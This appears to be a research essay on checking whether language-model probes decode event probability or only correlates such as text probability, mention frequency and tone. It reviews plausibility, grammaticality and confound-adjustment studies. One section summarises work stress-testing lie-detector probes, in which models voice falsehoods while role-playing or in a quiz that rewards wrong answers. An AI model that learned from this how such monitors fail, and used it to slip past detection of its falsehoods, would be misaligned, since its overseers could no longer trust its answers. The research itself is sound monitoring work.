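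Reporting bias makes a stronger test possible, using two sets of events. The likelier events get more coverage in the first set, such as elections held on schedule compared with elections postponed, and less coverage in the second, such as bridges that stay open compared with bridges that collapse. A probe that reads mention frequency will do well on the first set but rank the second in the wrong order. A probe that ranks both sets correctly must be using information other than mention frequency.

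Forecasting questions about events after the training cutoff need a different count, since the training text can't contain their outcomes. The researcher can count earlier events of the same kind, or mentions of the people and organisations involved. For models with secret training data, a public corpus can only approximate the real counts.

### When text probability follows plausibility

The better text probability predicts which of two events is likelier, the more serious a rival it is to event probability. Kauf and colleagues (2022) tested this on 1,215 pairs of sentences, with five models from BERT (2018) to MPT (2023). A model passed if it gave the plausible sentence in a pair the higher probability. The models almost always passed when the alternative was impossible, as in "The laptop bought the teacher". They were less consistent when the alternative was merely unlikely, as in "The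 boy tutored the nanny" against "The nanny tutored the boy".

Plausibility and surface features both affected the scores. The scores carried over well from active to passive sentences but less well to synonyms, so "The instructor purchased the computer" could score differently from "The teacher bought the laptop". A probability that reflected only the event would not change with the choice of synonym. The study also examined the models layer by layer and concluded that plausibility is an organising dimension of their internal representations, which is encouraging for probes. But plausible sentences in these sets also tend to have higher text probability, so a direction that separates them from implausible ones may reflect text probability instead of plausibility.

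Kauf and colleagues (2024) defended text probability as a measure of plausibility. They compared the log probabilities of sentences with the models' answers to direct questions, using the base and instruction-tuned versions of Mistral, Falcon and MPT, each with 7 billion parameters.

| Kind of pair | Example of the less plausible sentence | Accuracy of log probability |
|---|---|---|
| Impossible, roles swapped | The laptop bought the teacher | 93–97% |
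| Unlikely, one word changed | The actor won the battle | 91–93% |
| Unlikely, roles swapped | The boy tutored the nanny | 71–82% |

Asking the models directly was much less reliable. Falcon and MPT were at chance with every prompt. On the hardest pairs, instruction-tuned Mistral scored 84% when asked to choose the more plausible sentence, compared with 73% using its log probabilities, but it fell to chance with a slightly different prompt. The conclusion that log probabilities are more reliable seems right for these models. But a badly worded question is a weak comparison, and an accuracy of 71% means that text probability is still well short of event probability.

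The paper also explains that pairs are necessary because log probability depends on word frequency, length and tokenization, and comparing two similar sentences cancels much of this. Without pairs, length alone can outweigh the effect of how likely the event is. If each token has a probability of 0.1 on average, a sentence of 10 tokens has a probability of 10⁻¹⁰ and one of 15 tokens has a probability of 10⁻¹⁵. The longer sentence is 100,000 times less probable, even if it describes a sunrise and the shorter one describes a meteorite hitting the White House. Forecasting questions vary a lot in length, so total log probability will probably predict their outcomes badly. The average per token, or the probability of the few words that name the outcome, is a fairer test of how much a probe could gain from text probability.

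### A parking ticket from the brake

Michaelov, Estacio and colleagues (2025), in *Not quite Sherlock Holmes*, looked for pairs on which text probability would fail. In ordinary sentences, typical events are possible, and the words that describe them are related to each other. They used sentences from earlier studies of human readers in which these properties come apart. "The cure for the disease was discovered by the" can end in five ways:

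- "doctor" (typical and related to the topic);
- "patient" (possible but atypical, related);
- "guest" (possible but atypical, unrelated);
- "medication" (impossible, related);
- "stamp" (impossible, unrelated).

A model was correct if it gave the possible sentence a higher probability than the impossible one. Each row below shows the endings from this example, but the percentages cover all 154 English pairs of that type.

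| Possible ending | Impossible ending | Llama 3.1 8B | Gemma 2 9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| doctor | stamp | 100% | 100% |
| doctor | medication | 98% | 94% |
| patient | stamp | 97% | 97% |
| patient | medication | 79% | 73% |
| guest | stamp | 79% | 75% |
| guest | medication | 31% | 17% |

In the last row, both models assign the impossible sentence a higher probability in most pairs. For example, they are more likely to write that a car got a parking ticket from "the brake" than from "the explorer". Every model that Michaelov and colleagues tested scored below chance on these English pairs, with accuracies from 17% to 43%. On similar Mandarin pairs, accuracies ranged from 22% to 50%.

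In the Pythia models, which range from 14 million to 12 billion parameters, performance on this comparison never rose above chance, although it improved with size and training on most of the others. If anything, the larger models got worse at this comparison as training went on. In a statistical analysis of individual pairs, relatedness and typicality each affected the result when the other was held constant. The frequency of the two words also affected the result, and Michaelov and colleagues flag it as a confound for future work.

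These results are consistent with the defence of log probabilities. Log probability does very well when word association or animacy supports the plausible sentence, as with actors and awards. It does moderately well when the two sentences contain the same words in a different order, since association then gives little help. It fails when association favours the implausible sentence. This account fits all the results, though the percentages aren't strictly comparable because the studies used different models and sentences.

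Text probability measures what a writer is likely to put next, and "brake" appears near "car" far more often than "explorer" does, so it doesn't show that the models believe brakes can issue parking tickets. The activations may contain better information about the event. Lepori and colleagues found that their plausibility vectors outperformed text probability on misleading pairs in larger models.

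The pairs are therefore useful for testing probes. On Llama 3.1 8B, a probe that read only text probability would be right about 31% of the time on the last type of pair, while a probe that read plausibility should be right well over half the time. However, all the impossible sentences have an inanimate object doing something only a living thing can do, so a probe that checked only for animacy would also pass. Possible events with measured probabilities, such as a guest or a patient discovering a cure, would be closer to forecasting.

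### An early test with likely and unlikely text

Researchers who decode truth have worried about text probability for longer. In 2023, Marks and Tegmark built a set of texts that made no factual claim and ended in either a model's most likely next token or its hundredth most likely. They trained probes to tell the two kinds apart, then tested them on true and false statements. If truth probes worked by detecting probable text, these probes should have been good at detecting truth.

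Text probability was generally a poor predictor of whether a statement was true. It did better than chance on plain statements about cities, where true statements also tend to be more probable, but poorly on sets where truth and text probability were unrelated or went in opposite directions. This was good evidence that the models encode something about truth beyond the probability of the text.

The experiment shows only that a text-probability probe can't replace a truth probe. A truth probe might still respond partly to text probability, and finding out would require testing it on statements where truth and text probability diverge. Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) acknowledge in *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* that truth probes may track how likely a statement is to appear.

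Their own results illustrate the difficulty. They had models play historical figures and scored false statements that the figure would have believed and false statements that the figure would have rejected. Darwin, for example, would have believed a claim about the luminiferous aether. Across all 15 historical characters, the probe gave relatively higher readouts to statements the character would have believed. That might weakly reflect the character's beliefs. But a Victorian naturalist is also more likely to write such a sentence, so a probe partly sensitive to text probability would produce the same pattern.

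### Reversing the correlation in training

One remedy is to choose training sentences so that text probability points the wrong way. Li and Kim (2026), in *Linear Representations of Grammaticality in Neural Language Models*, did this for probes that decode whether a sentence is grammatical. Models usually give grammatical sentences higher probabilities, so a probe could score well by reading text probability. They used 25 models and more than 200 English sets of sentences, each built around a particular kind of error, and trained three probes to test on each set:

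- The baseline probe used sentences from the other sets without regard to text probability.
- The "favour" probe used grammatical sentences from the most probable fifth and ungrammatical ones from the least probable fifth.
- The "counter" probe used grammatical sentences from the least probable fifth and ungrammatical ones from the most probable fifth.

A counter probe that read only text probability would learn to label improbable sentences as grammatical, and would be wrong more often than right on ordinary test sentences. But the counter probes did almost as well as the baseline. The largest drop in average accuracy for any model was 3.19 percentage points, and one model improved by 6.12. The favour probes, trained on data where the grammatical sentences were the more probable ones, changed by between −2.61 and +1.53 points.

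The average can hide large drops in performance, because many baseline probes were near chance on some kinds of error and could not fall much further. Li and Kim therefore also examined just the cases where the baseline probe had succeeded, meaning it beat probes trained on shuffled labels by at least 5 points. Except in the smallest models, the counter probe nearly always succeeded in those cases too.

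The result is more convincing because Li and Kim used a difference vector, which, unlike logistic regression, can't adjust its direction to exclude a correlated variable. If text probability had a strong linear effect on these activations, the counter vector would have included it with the wrong sign, and accuracy should have fallen.

The remaining explanation is that the probe detects a single surprising word, which the resampling would not rule out. A sentence's probability also depends on its length and vocabulary, so an ungrammatical sentence can be among the most probable in the collection and still contain a very surprising word. "The dogs likes to jump" is short and simple, but "likes" is unlikely after "dogs". The same problem would arise with event probability. "Someone chilled a drink using fire" may be more probable than a long, technical description of a refrigerator, even though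 "fire" is surprising there.

Another of their experiments suggests that the probes weren't relying on a general signal of improbable text. If grammaticality probes and probes for other properties, such as plausibility and truth, all read text probability, each kind should work on the other's sentences. Grammaticality probes succeeded on only 11% of the sentence sets for other properties, and probes trained on those sets succeeded on about 11% of the grammaticality sets. Probes trained on one set of grammatical errors succeeded on 56% of the other grammaticality sets. The comparison is rough, because some of the other properties, such as how easy a sentence is to picture, may have little to do with text probability.

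To apply the method to event probability, a researcher could write ten descriptions of each event, compute the text probability of each description, and train the probe on the least probable description of each likely event and the most probable description of each unlikely one. The training set would then include "Our local star shall ascend on the morrow" as a near-certain event and "The dog will win the election" as a very unlikely one. If the probe still works on ordinary sentences, text probability can't explain its score. If it fails, the cause might be text probability or the pompous style shared by the likely events, so the researcher should make descriptions improbable in several ways.

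### A test in which the false answer is more probable

The other remedy is to keep the probe unchanged and test it on data where the correlation is reversed. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) tested existing probes for truth and lying this way. They first measured text probability in their main dataset, which pairs honest answers with falsehoods that a model gave while playing characters such as a flat-earther. The honest answer was more probable in 83% of pairs on average, so a probe could have ranked most pairs correctly from text probability alone.

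To reverse this, they put the model in the middle of a quiz that rewards wrong answers. Each round asks a simple question, such as whether 7 is a prime number, and states the correct answer. The previous rounds show the model mostly answering incorrectly and receiving a point for each wrong answer, so by the seventeenth round a wrong answer is the expected continuation. The wrong answer's average log probability was −0.001, which corresponds to 99.9%, while the correct answer's was −4.383, or about 1.2%. The wrong answer was more probable in all 100 pairs.

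A probe that reads truth should have an AUROC near 1 on this test, and one that reads only text probability should have an AUROC of 0. The table shows some of the results. All the probes are linear, so they differ mainly in their training data.

| What the probe learned from | Llama 3.3 70B | Gemma 3 27B | Gemma 4 31B |
|---|---|---|---|
| True and false statements, plain and negated | 0.982 | 0.956 | 0.592 |
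| The same statements as chat replies | 1.000 | 0.836 | 0.999 |
| Chat replies plus forced wrong answers | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.993 |
| Answers to "Did you lie?" | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| True facts after a request for honesty or dishonesty | 0.399 | 0.370 | 0.526 |
| "Yes" and "no" to "Are you a helpful AI?" | 0.791 | 0.558 | 0.257 |

The probes in the first two rows mostly pass. Their training data included negated statements, which may have helped because truth and text probability tend to go in opposite directions for such statements. The probe in the fifth row does badly on all three models. Its training statements were all true, and only the instruction before them changed, so it could fit the data without learning anything about truth.

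Scores around 0.4 or 0.5 are poor, but a probe that read only text probability would score near zero. von Klinski and colleagues found much stronger reversals on another test, in which the wrong answer followed a formatting instruction and the correct answer broke it. On that test, seven of the nine earlier probes scored below 0.2 on Llama. These probes seem to have been more sensitive to whether the model was following instructions than to text probability.

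Compliance is difficult to separate completely from the probability of the text, because models usually follow instructions, so a compliant answer is usually a probable one. In the quiz, the more probable answer is also the one that earns a point, so a low score could mean that a probe was tracking the reward. A probe could also get a high score by detecting whether the reply agrees with the correct answer, which the prompt states.

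The forced wrong answers in the third row are the proposed fix. The system prompt tells the model to answer "No" to every question, and the user asks whether oxygen has the symbol O. The training set includes both answers, with "Yes" labelled true, although the model puts more than 99% of its probability on "No". Adding these examples raised the score on Gemma 3 from 0.836 to 1.000. On Llama, the chat-format probe already scored 1.000 without them, but the score on the formatting test rose from 0.105 to 1.000.

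A probe that passes the quiz can still fail elsewhere. On Gemma 4, the "Did you lie?" probe had an AUROC of at least 0.99 on all of the study's tests with reversed correlates. But its AUROC was only 0.171 when true and false answers both followed the instruction to play a flat-earther or a similar character. A correlate that the tests did not reverse was presumably responsible.

### Reversing text probability for a bag of marbles

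The same approach works for event probability if the chances are known. A bag holds nine red marbles and one blue one. The prompt asks the model to complete "The next marble will be" with either the more likely or the less likely colour, and the experimenter supplies both completions in each case:

| Instruction | Completion | Event probability | Text probability of the colour |
|---|---|---|---|
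| Name the more likely colour | red | 0.9 | High |
| Name the more likely colour | blue | 0.1 | Low |
| Name the less likely colour | red | 0.9 | Low |
| Name the less likely colour | blue | 0.1 | High |

A probe that reads event probability should give high readouts for red and low ones for blue under both instructions, while a probe that reads text probability should reverse that order when the instruction changes. This test separates the two probabilities, which coincided in the experiments by Balcells and colleagues, where the next event was also the next token. The experimenter should again swap the colours in half of the items and measure the text probabilities to confirm that the instruction worked.

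Here, as in the quiz, the more probable completion is also the one the prompt asks for. A typing exercise can avoid this overlap by repeating "The next marble will be blue" ten times before the prompt describes the bag. The repetition makes the model more likely to produce those words again, without instructing it to name the less likely colour. If the readout for blue rises after the exercise, the probe is sensitive to text probability, unless the model has taken the exercise as evidence about the bag. Using the same repeated sentence to refer to an unrelated bag would help to check for that, since it should raise the text probability just as much but give the model less reason to change its estimate.

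## Can statistics remove a correlate after the data are collected?

Researchers can cross or reverse a correlate only if they can choose the sentences. They can't do this with real forecasting questions, but they can measure the known correlates of each event and adjust for them in the analysis. Neuroscientists who decode information from brain recordings have used similar adjustments for years, and their tests show that several common versions give misleading scores.

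### What the activations add to the correlates

Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021), in *Conditional probing*, proposed a comparison between two predictors. For event probability, it would work like this:

1. Train a predictor on the correlates alone, such as topic, template, hedging words and text probability, and record its cross-entropy on held-out events.
2. Train the same kind of predictor on the correlates and the activations together, and record its cross-entropy on the same events.
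3. Subtract the second loss from the first.

If Y is the outcome, C the correlates and H the activations, the result estimates

H_V(Y|C) − H_V(Y|C,H).

V is the set of predictors the researcher allows, such as all linear ones, and H_V(Y|C) is the lowest average loss any of them can reach when predicting Y from C.

Take again two topics of 50 questions, where 80% of questions on one and 20% on the other resolve "yes". Suppose the activations contain no trace of the topic, but do contain one clue about each event, which points to the right outcome 75% of the time in both topics. With logarithms to base 2, so that the loss is in bits, the best predictors would have these losses:

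| Inputs | Loss in bits |
|---|---|
| None | 1.000 |
| Topic | 0.722 |
| Activations | 0.811 |
| Topic and activations | 0.599 |

Researchers usually compare against a baseline by scoring one probe on the activations and another on the correlate, then subtracting. Here, the activations would score 0.089 bits worse than the topic, which looks like a failure. Conditional probing instead measures what the activations add to the topic, which is 0.123 bits. If the activations contained only the topic, their loss would equal the topic's and the conditional gain would be zero. The gain would also be zero for a probe that reads only the word "likely", provided the researcher had included that word among the correlates.

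In theory the gain can't be negative, because a predictor can give the activations zero weight. In practice, a probe with 4,096 extra inputs trained on only a few hundred questions can overfit so badly that its held-out loss rises, even if the activations contain useful information. Penalizing large weights helps, as does replacing the activations with a single number, the readout of a probe trained on other events.

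### A case study with parts of speech

Hewitt and Liang suspected that their part-of-speech probe did better on ELMo's first layer than on its second because word identity is easier to read from the first layer. Hewitt and colleagues tested this by using ELMo's fixed word vectors as the baseline, and did the same with RoBERTa, a 12-layer transformer. The figures below are in bits, and higher values mean more information about parts of speech.

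| Layer | Difference between separate scores | Conditional gain |
|---|---|---|
| ELMo, first | 0.20 | 0.22 |
| ELMo, second | 0.16 | 0.20 |
| RoBERTa, fourth | 0.22 | 0.23 |
| RoBERTa, twelfth | 0.18 | 0.22 |

When layers are scored separately, RoBERTa loses about a fifth of this information between the fourth layer and the last, but the conditional gain falls by only about 3%. The later layers had mostly lost information that the word vectors already supplied, so the suspicion about word identity was largely right. Conditioning narrowed the differences between layers less for grammatical relations, and had no real effect on them for named entities or sentiment.

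Conditioning on the topic could correct a comparison between layers for an event-probability probe in the same way.

### Adding text probability to a grammaticality probe

*Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models* tested whether probes that read grammaticality from the activations improve when they also receive the sentence's average log probability per token. The added input brought no consistent improvement across six models and three sets of test sentences. This nested comparison measures what text probability adds to the activations, which is the reverse of conditional probing.

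The lack of improvement doesn't show that the probes ignored text probability, because the activations already contained much of that information. A linear regression on the activations explained between 51% and 73% of the variance in average log probability, depending on the model and on whether the study used every token or only the last. A probe that relied heavily on text probability would therefore have gained little from receiving it again.

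Other results from the study come closer to answering the question. On the largest test set, text probability alone had an AUROC of about 0.6, compared with 0.71 to 0.79 for the probes. A predictor given both inputs could do at least as well as the probes, so the activations must add information that text probability lacks. On pairs of sentences that differed in plausibility, text probability did better than the grammaticality probe. A probe that was just a noisy copy of text probability should have done worse than text probability on both kinds of test.

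### Partial correlation

If a researcher already has one readout per event and a graded measure of likelihood, such as a market price, partial correlation is a simpler adjustment. It needs only three ordinary correlations. With R for the readout, L for likelihood and C for the correlate,

r(R,L|C) = [r(R,L) − r(R,C) × r(L,C)] / √[(1 − r(R,C)²)(1 − r(L,C)²)].

Suppose the readout and likelihood correlate at 0.60, the readout and the correlate at 0.70, and likelihood and the correlate at 0.80. If the readout and likelihood were related only through the correlate, we would expect them to correlate at 0.70 × 0.80, or 0.56. The partial correlation is the excess over this, 0.04, divided by √(0.51 × 0.36), or about 0.43, which gives about 0.09. With 200 events, the 95% margin is about ±0.14, so this would not be good evidence that the readout tracks anything beyond the correlate.

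One can get the same number by fitting two straight lines, one predicting the readout from the correlate and the other predicting likelihood from the correlate, and then correlating their errors. For example, events with higher readouts than their mention frequency predicts should also be more likely than it predicts.

### A noisy measure leaves part of the correlate behind

The formula assumes that the researcher has measured the correlate exactly. Westfall and Yarkoni (2016), in *Statistically Controlling for Confounding Constructs Is Harder than You Think*, show that controlling for an imprecise measure can leave a spurious correlation. They simulated data on ice cream sales and deaths in swimming pools, which both rise on hot days and correlated at 0.49 over 120 days. Controlling for the recorded temperature reduced the correlation to −0.02, but controlling for people's ratings of how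 hot it felt reduced it only to 0.33, which was still highly significant. In 10,000 repetitions, a significant spurious correlation remained 92% of the time after controlling for the ratings.

The heat ratings had a reliability of 0.40, meaning that 40% of their variance reflected the real temperature. Mention frequency and emotional tone are also measured imperfectly, since search terms miss paraphrases and one person's ratings of tone are unreliable. Suppose a readout is related to likelihood only through mention frequency, with the same correlations of 0.70 and 0.80 as before. The readout and likelihood then correlate at 0.56, and the true partial correlation is zero. If the counts have a reliability of 0.5, both correlations with the counts are multiplied by √0.5, falling to about 0.50 and 0.57, and the formula gives a partial correlation of 0.39. Even with a reliability of 0.8, it gives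 0.21.

Collecting more events raises the false-positive rate, because a larger sample makes it easier to detect a spurious association that remains after the adjustment. Westfall and Yarkoni calculate that a test with a nominal false-positive rate of 5% has an actual rate of 9% with 300 cases, correlations of 0.4 and a reliability of 0.8. With 30,000 cases, the actual rate is 25%, even though the correlations are only 0.2.

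Conditional probing has the same problem, possibly to a greater degree. A language model may represent an article's tone more accurately than a five-point rating does. Adding the activations to the rating would then reduce the loss by supplying a better measure of tone, even if the activations contained nothing else about the event.

Westfall and Yarkoni recommend a structural equation model, which explicitly includes measurement error. The model requires an estimate of reliability, which the researcher can get for tone by comparing two people's ratings of the same articles, and for mention frequency by checking a sample of the counts by hand. A simpler precaution is to recalculate the partial correlation for several plausible reliabilities and see whether it remains.

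### Subtracting the correlate from the activations

Confound regression changes the probe's inputs. For each entry h_j of the activation vector, the researcher fits

h_j = a_j + b_j C + error,

keeps only the error, and trains a new probe on it. If the correlate is the topic, this amounts to subtracting each topic's average activation vector from the events on that topic.

Snoek, Miletić and Scholte (2018), in *How to control for confounds in decoding analyses of neuroimaging data*, tested the method by predicting people's sex from local differences in brain structure, using scans of 122 women and 95 men. Men have larger brains on average, and a classifier given only brain size did well, with an F1 score (a measure that combines missed cases and false alarms) of about 0.8. A successful adjustment should therefore have lowered the scores of the full classifiers, but not below chance.

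When Snoek and colleagues fitted the regressions to all the scans before dividing them into training and test sets, scores fell very low, and some were significantly below chance. Fitting to the whole dataset makes each feature's overall correlation with brain size exactly zero. So if a feature happens to correlate slightly positively with brain size in the training set, it tends to correlate negatively in the test set. Because brain size correlates strongly with sex, a classifier that learns the chance pattern tends to get more test cases wrong than it would by guessing.

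Fitting the regressions on each fold's training set and applying the same a_j and b_j to the test set removed the bias. *Distributed activity in the human posterior putamen distinguishes goal-directed from habitual control*, a later brain-imaging study, does this and also uses only training data to put its confounds on a common scale. An event-probability study should do the same.

Adding the correlate to the probe's inputs and reporting the combined score does not control for the correlate. Snoek and colleagues point out that in ordinary regression, this adjusts the estimated effect of each input but not the overall fit, which an extra input can only improve. A probe given both topic and activations will score well if the topic alone predicts the outcome. Conditional probing avoids this problem by subtracting the score the correlates alone achieve.

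Another method adjusts the labels instead of the activations, by subtracting the topic's base rate from each outcome. In the two-topic example, an event that happened would get a label of 0.2 in the 80% topic and 0.8 in the 20% topic. Labels within each topic then average zero, so a probe that detects only the topic cannot predict them. A probe trained on these labels estimates how far an event departs from its topic's base rate, rather than the event's probability. Here too, the base rates have to come from the training set.

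### Dropping events until the correlation disappears

A researcher could instead discard events until the correlate no longer predicts the outcome, as in matching by mention count. Snoek and colleagues also tried this, dropping 46% of the scans in one analysis and 40% in another. The classifiers often did better afterwards, even though they had far fewer scans to learn from and could no longer use brain size.

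This happened because the dropped scans were harder to classify. In a simulation chosen because it showed the effect clearly, accuracy rose from 59% to 80%. The original classifier had misclassified 75% of the cases that the procedure removed, but only 20% of those it kept. A steady score after matching is therefore weaker evidence than it seems. Researchers can check for this bias by applying the original probe to the kept and dropped events separately.

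Cross-validation can also give misleading accuracies on balanced data. Suppose 50 events happened and 50 didn't, and the researcher holds out one event at a time. The held-out event's outcome is always the less common one in the training set, by 49 to 50, so a predictor that always chooses the more common outcome will be wrong every time. Görgen, Hebart and colleagues (2018) warn in *The same analysis approach* that such interactions between design and cross-validation can produce both inflated and below-chance accuracies. They recommend running the identical analysis on the design variables and on control data. For an event-probability probe, the researcher would replace the activations with the correlate and keep the same folds, adjustments and scoring. If the correlate still predicts the held-out outcomes after the adjustment, the adjustment has failed.

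### Erasing a direction

Confound regression requires a measurement of the correlate for every test event. Concept erasure removes a direction from the activations instead, so the researcher needs those measurements only for the training events. One simple version has four steps:

1. Subtract the average training activation from every vector.
2. Compute a vector v whose j-th entry is the covariance between h_j and the correlate C over the training events.
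3. Replace every vector h, in training and test, with h′ = h − [(v·h)/(v·v)] v.
4. Train a new probe on the vectors h′.

For example, if v is (3, 4) and h is (5, 10), then v·h is 55 and v·v is 25. The method subtracts 2.2 × (3, 4) and leaves (−1.6, 1.2), which has no component along v.

The covariance between h′ and the correlate on the training events is v − [(v·v)/(v·v)] v, which is zero. No linear regression on h′ can therefore predict the correlate better than a constant on those events. With several correlates, the researcher has to remove the whole space spanned by their v vectors. Removing the weight vector of a probe trained to detect the correlate is less thorough, because other directions may carry the same information. The researcher then has to train another probe on what remains, remove its weight vector too, and repeat until a new probe can't detect the correlate. With either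 method, the researcher should check on held-out events that a new probe can't recover the correlate.

Erasure can remove likelihood too. Suppose the activations represent only likelihood, along one direction, and likelihood correlates at 0.80 with mention frequency. The activations then covary with mention frequency along that same direction, so v, the direction that erasure removes, is the likelihood direction. Removing it leaves the new probe no signal, even though the activations never encoded mention frequency. Confound regression would subtract only the part of likelihood that mention frequency predicts, leaving 36% of its variance. A collapse in the score after erasure is therefore poor evidence that the original probe relied on the correlate.

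### What linear removal leaves, and what it can add

Subtracting a straight-line fit removes only a straight-line relationship. Suppose one entry of the activation vector is 0 for plain sentences and either +1 or −1, equally often, for hedged ones. Its average is 0 in both groups, so neither confound regression nor erasure changes it. Yet its absolute value identifies every hedged sentence. A linear probe can't detect hedging from this entry alone, but a probe with a hidden layer can.

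A linear probe can still benefit from a correlate if the researcher controls for it on the wrong scale. If the activations vary with the logarithm of an event's mention count, regressing them on the raw count will leave much of the relationship in place. Adding the logarithm, a squared term or a set of bins to the regression reduces this risk.

Confound regression can also add information about the correlate to the features. Suppose one feature is always 0 or 1, and its average is 0.50 for plain sentences and 0.52 for hedged ones. Subtracting each group's average gives −0.50 or 0.50 for plain sentences and −0.52 or 0.48 for hedged ones. The feature's exact value now identifies the group every time, although its original value barely distinguished the two.

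Hamdan, Love and colleagues (2023), in *Confound-leakage*, showed that regressing a confound out of the features can leak information about the prediction target into them. They tested the most extreme case, using the target itself as the confound. In data on whether bank customers would take up a deposit, a small decision tree had an AUROC of 0.75 on the original features and 0.98 after confound regression, which should have removed everything useful. When they first shuffled each feature to destroy its relationship with the target, the tree scored 0.48 without confound regression and 0.99 with it. Across ten standard datasets, confound regression raised the scores of decision trees on eight and of small neural networks on seven.

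Regressing out an ordinary confound can also leak information about it into the features. When Hamdan and colleagues used 6,016 speech features to distinguish people with attention-deficit/hyperactivity disorder from controls, regressing out depression scores raised the AUROC from 0.71 to 0.91. The AUROC was 0.84 even with shuffled features, so most of the apparent success came from leaked depression scores.

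Hamdan and colleagues found no leakage with linear models, though they don't rule it out, which is another reason to prefer a linear probe after this adjustment. A two-layer probe like the one for poker equity would be at greater risk. A higher score after removing a correlate should be investigated. It may come from leakage, but removing an irrelevant source of variation can also make a real signal easier to find. Shuffling the features and then repeating the adjustment helps to distinguish these causes. However, ordinary shuffling missed the leak in one of Hamdan and colleagues' simulations, so passing this test doesn't rule out leakage.

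### When the correlate is part of the likelihood

Removing a correlate can be a mistake even if it is measured perfectly and its effect is purely linear. Suppose a readout contains only likelihood and random noise, and correlates with likelihood at 0.75. If likelihood correlates with mention frequency at 0.80, the readout correlates with mention frequency at 0.75 × 0.80, or 0.60. The partial correlation between the readout and likelihood, controlling for mention frequency, is then about 0.56, although the readout never used mention frequency. It is lower than 0.75 because the adjustment removes the part of likelihood shared with mention frequency but leaves all of the noise.

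The loss is more serious when the correlate is evidence about the event, such as a base rate or an informed analyst's use of "likely". A probe that reads the model's estimate should give a higher readout after the analyst's remark, but a probe that responds only to the word "likely" might do the same. Because both readouts correlate with the word, controlling for it lowers both probes' scores.

No calculation on the correlations can distinguish these cases. *Adjusting for covariates representing potential confounders, mediators, or competing predictors* explains why with an example from medicine. If energy intake is associated with blood pressure, sodium intake might be a confounder that affects both, or a mediator through which energy intake has its effect. Both accounts can produce exactly the same correlations and call for the same statistical test. A researcher has to decide from other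 knowledge whether a correlate is a nuisance or part of how a good forecast is made. If the probe's score is reported with and without the adjustment, readers who disagree with that decision can use the other figure.

### When to build a new dataset

Statistical adjustment can also account only for the correlates a researcher lists. *Automatic and Fast Encoding of Representational Uncertainty* looked in magnetic recordings of brain activity for a signal of uncertainty, p(1 − p), where p is a relative frequency, and regressed out eight confounds, including average luminance. Most of the visual confounds in such an experiment are measurable properties of images the experimenters chose. With forecasting questions drawn from the news, nobody can be sure they have listed every phrase, topic and reporting habit that correlates with likelihood. A conditional gain of 0.12 bits shows only that the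 activations add 0.12 bits to what the listed correlates provide.

Adjustment also becomes less precise as the correlation r between likelihood and the correlate strengthens, because only 1 − r² of the variance in likelihood is independent of the correlate. Matching the precision of 200 events in a crossed design would take about 200/(1 − r²) events, which is 556 when r is 0.80 and 2,051 when r is 0.95. When r is 1, no number of events is enough, because the effects of the two variables cannot be separated.

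Redesigning the dataset is therefore better than adjustment when the correlation is high, the correlate is hard to measure, or important correlates are probably missing from the list. With the bag of marbles, a researcher can choose the number of red ones at random for each story. This breaks the link between the probability and every other feature of the story, including features nobody measured. Adjustment is still useful for small remaining imbalances, such as a slight difference in sentence length.

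Researchers cannot assign outcomes to real elections, but they can choose which questions to collect. *Confounds in neuroimaging* uses a study of physical strength to show how matching alone can lose data. If the study kept only men and women of equal strength, it would discard many of the strongest and weakest people, and the model would not be trained on them. Matching forecasting questions by tone would similarly discard most of the very unlikely disasters and most of the almost certain achievements. Adding new questions about probable disasters and improbable achievements would weaken the correlation between tone and probability without discarding either group.

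## Does the readout behave like a probability when the evidence changes?

A researcher who sets the number of red balls in an urn knows the correct probability for every item, and so can test more than whether likely events get higher readouts than unlikely ones. A probability has to change by specific amounts as the evidence changes, and the probabilities of related events have to be consistent with each other. A probe that reads a correlate of probability will usually break at least one of these rules, although it can satisfy surprisingly many of them.

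### Same ratio, different numbers

Suppose the text gives the contents of an urn, and the probe reads the activations at the end of "The next ball drawn will be red". Consider urns with 3 red balls out of 4, 30 out of 40, and 30 out of 100. The chance of red is 75% for the first two, so the readout should be about the same for both even though their numbers differ. The chance is only 30% for the third, so the readout should be lower than for the second even though both have 30 red balls. If the probe tracked the size of the first number instead, its readout would differ between the first two urns and stay the same between the last two.

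Adding an urn with 3 red balls out of 10 gives a crossed design:

| | 3 red balls | 30 red balls |
|---|---|---|
| 75% chance | 3 of 4 | 30 of 40 |
| 30% chance | 3 of 10 | 30 of 100 |

In each column, the urn with fewer balls has the higher chance, so a probe that gives higher readings for smaller totals would rank the urns correctly in both columns. It would rank 30 of 40 below 3 of 10, even though the larger urn has the higher chance.

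A probe that detects only whether red is the majority colour passes all these comparisons. Testing more levels, such as 10%, 30%, 45%, 55%, 70% and 90%, would expose it, because it returns one low value for the first three and one high value for the rest. Its readouts still have a correlation of 0.83 with the true chances, so a high correlation isn't enough. The readout also has to separate 55% from 70% and 70% from 90%. The modal difference vectors for plausibility categories would need to pass the same test.

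Half of the items should swap the colours, as with the bag of marbles. The wording should vary too. "Three quarters of the balls are red" gives the same chance as "30 of the 40 balls are red" without numerals, and a probe trained on one form should work on the other.

### One red ball, three correct answers

Now add the sentence "Someone draws a ball, and it is red". Its correct effect on the chance that the next ball is red depends on the rest of the text:

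- The urn holds 3 red balls out of 4, and the person keeps the ball. Two of the remaining three are red, so the chance falls from 75% to 67%.
- The urn is the same, but the person puts the ball back. The chance stays at 75%.
- The urn is large, nobody knows what it holds, and the person puts the ball back. If every proportion of red was equally likely to begin with, the chance rises from 50% to 67%.

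A probe that counts mentions of "red" would give a higher readout in all three cases.

The third case follows the rule that after k red balls in n draws, the chance that the next ball is red is (k + 1)/(n + 2). One red ball in two draws and 20 in 40 both give 50%, but another red ball raises the first estimate to 60% and the second only to 51%. So the correct readout can be the same for two prompts and then differ after the same new observation.

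In *Same Answer, Different Future*, Li, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested this with coin tosses on nine open models of 8 to 397 billion parameters, using the models' own predictions rather than probes. Each model saw either a full record of 64 tosses or a summary of the counts, followed by 16 new tosses. They used the shift in the model's prediction to calculate how many new tosses the old evidence was worth to it. The right answer is 64 in both cases. Across different questions about the coin, the record was worth 20 to 53 tosses and the summary 9 to 151. When three of the models reasoned in writing first, and so wrote the counts down, both forms were worth 58 to 67. A probe could therefore match a model's current prediction perfectly without showing how that prediction will change with new evidence.

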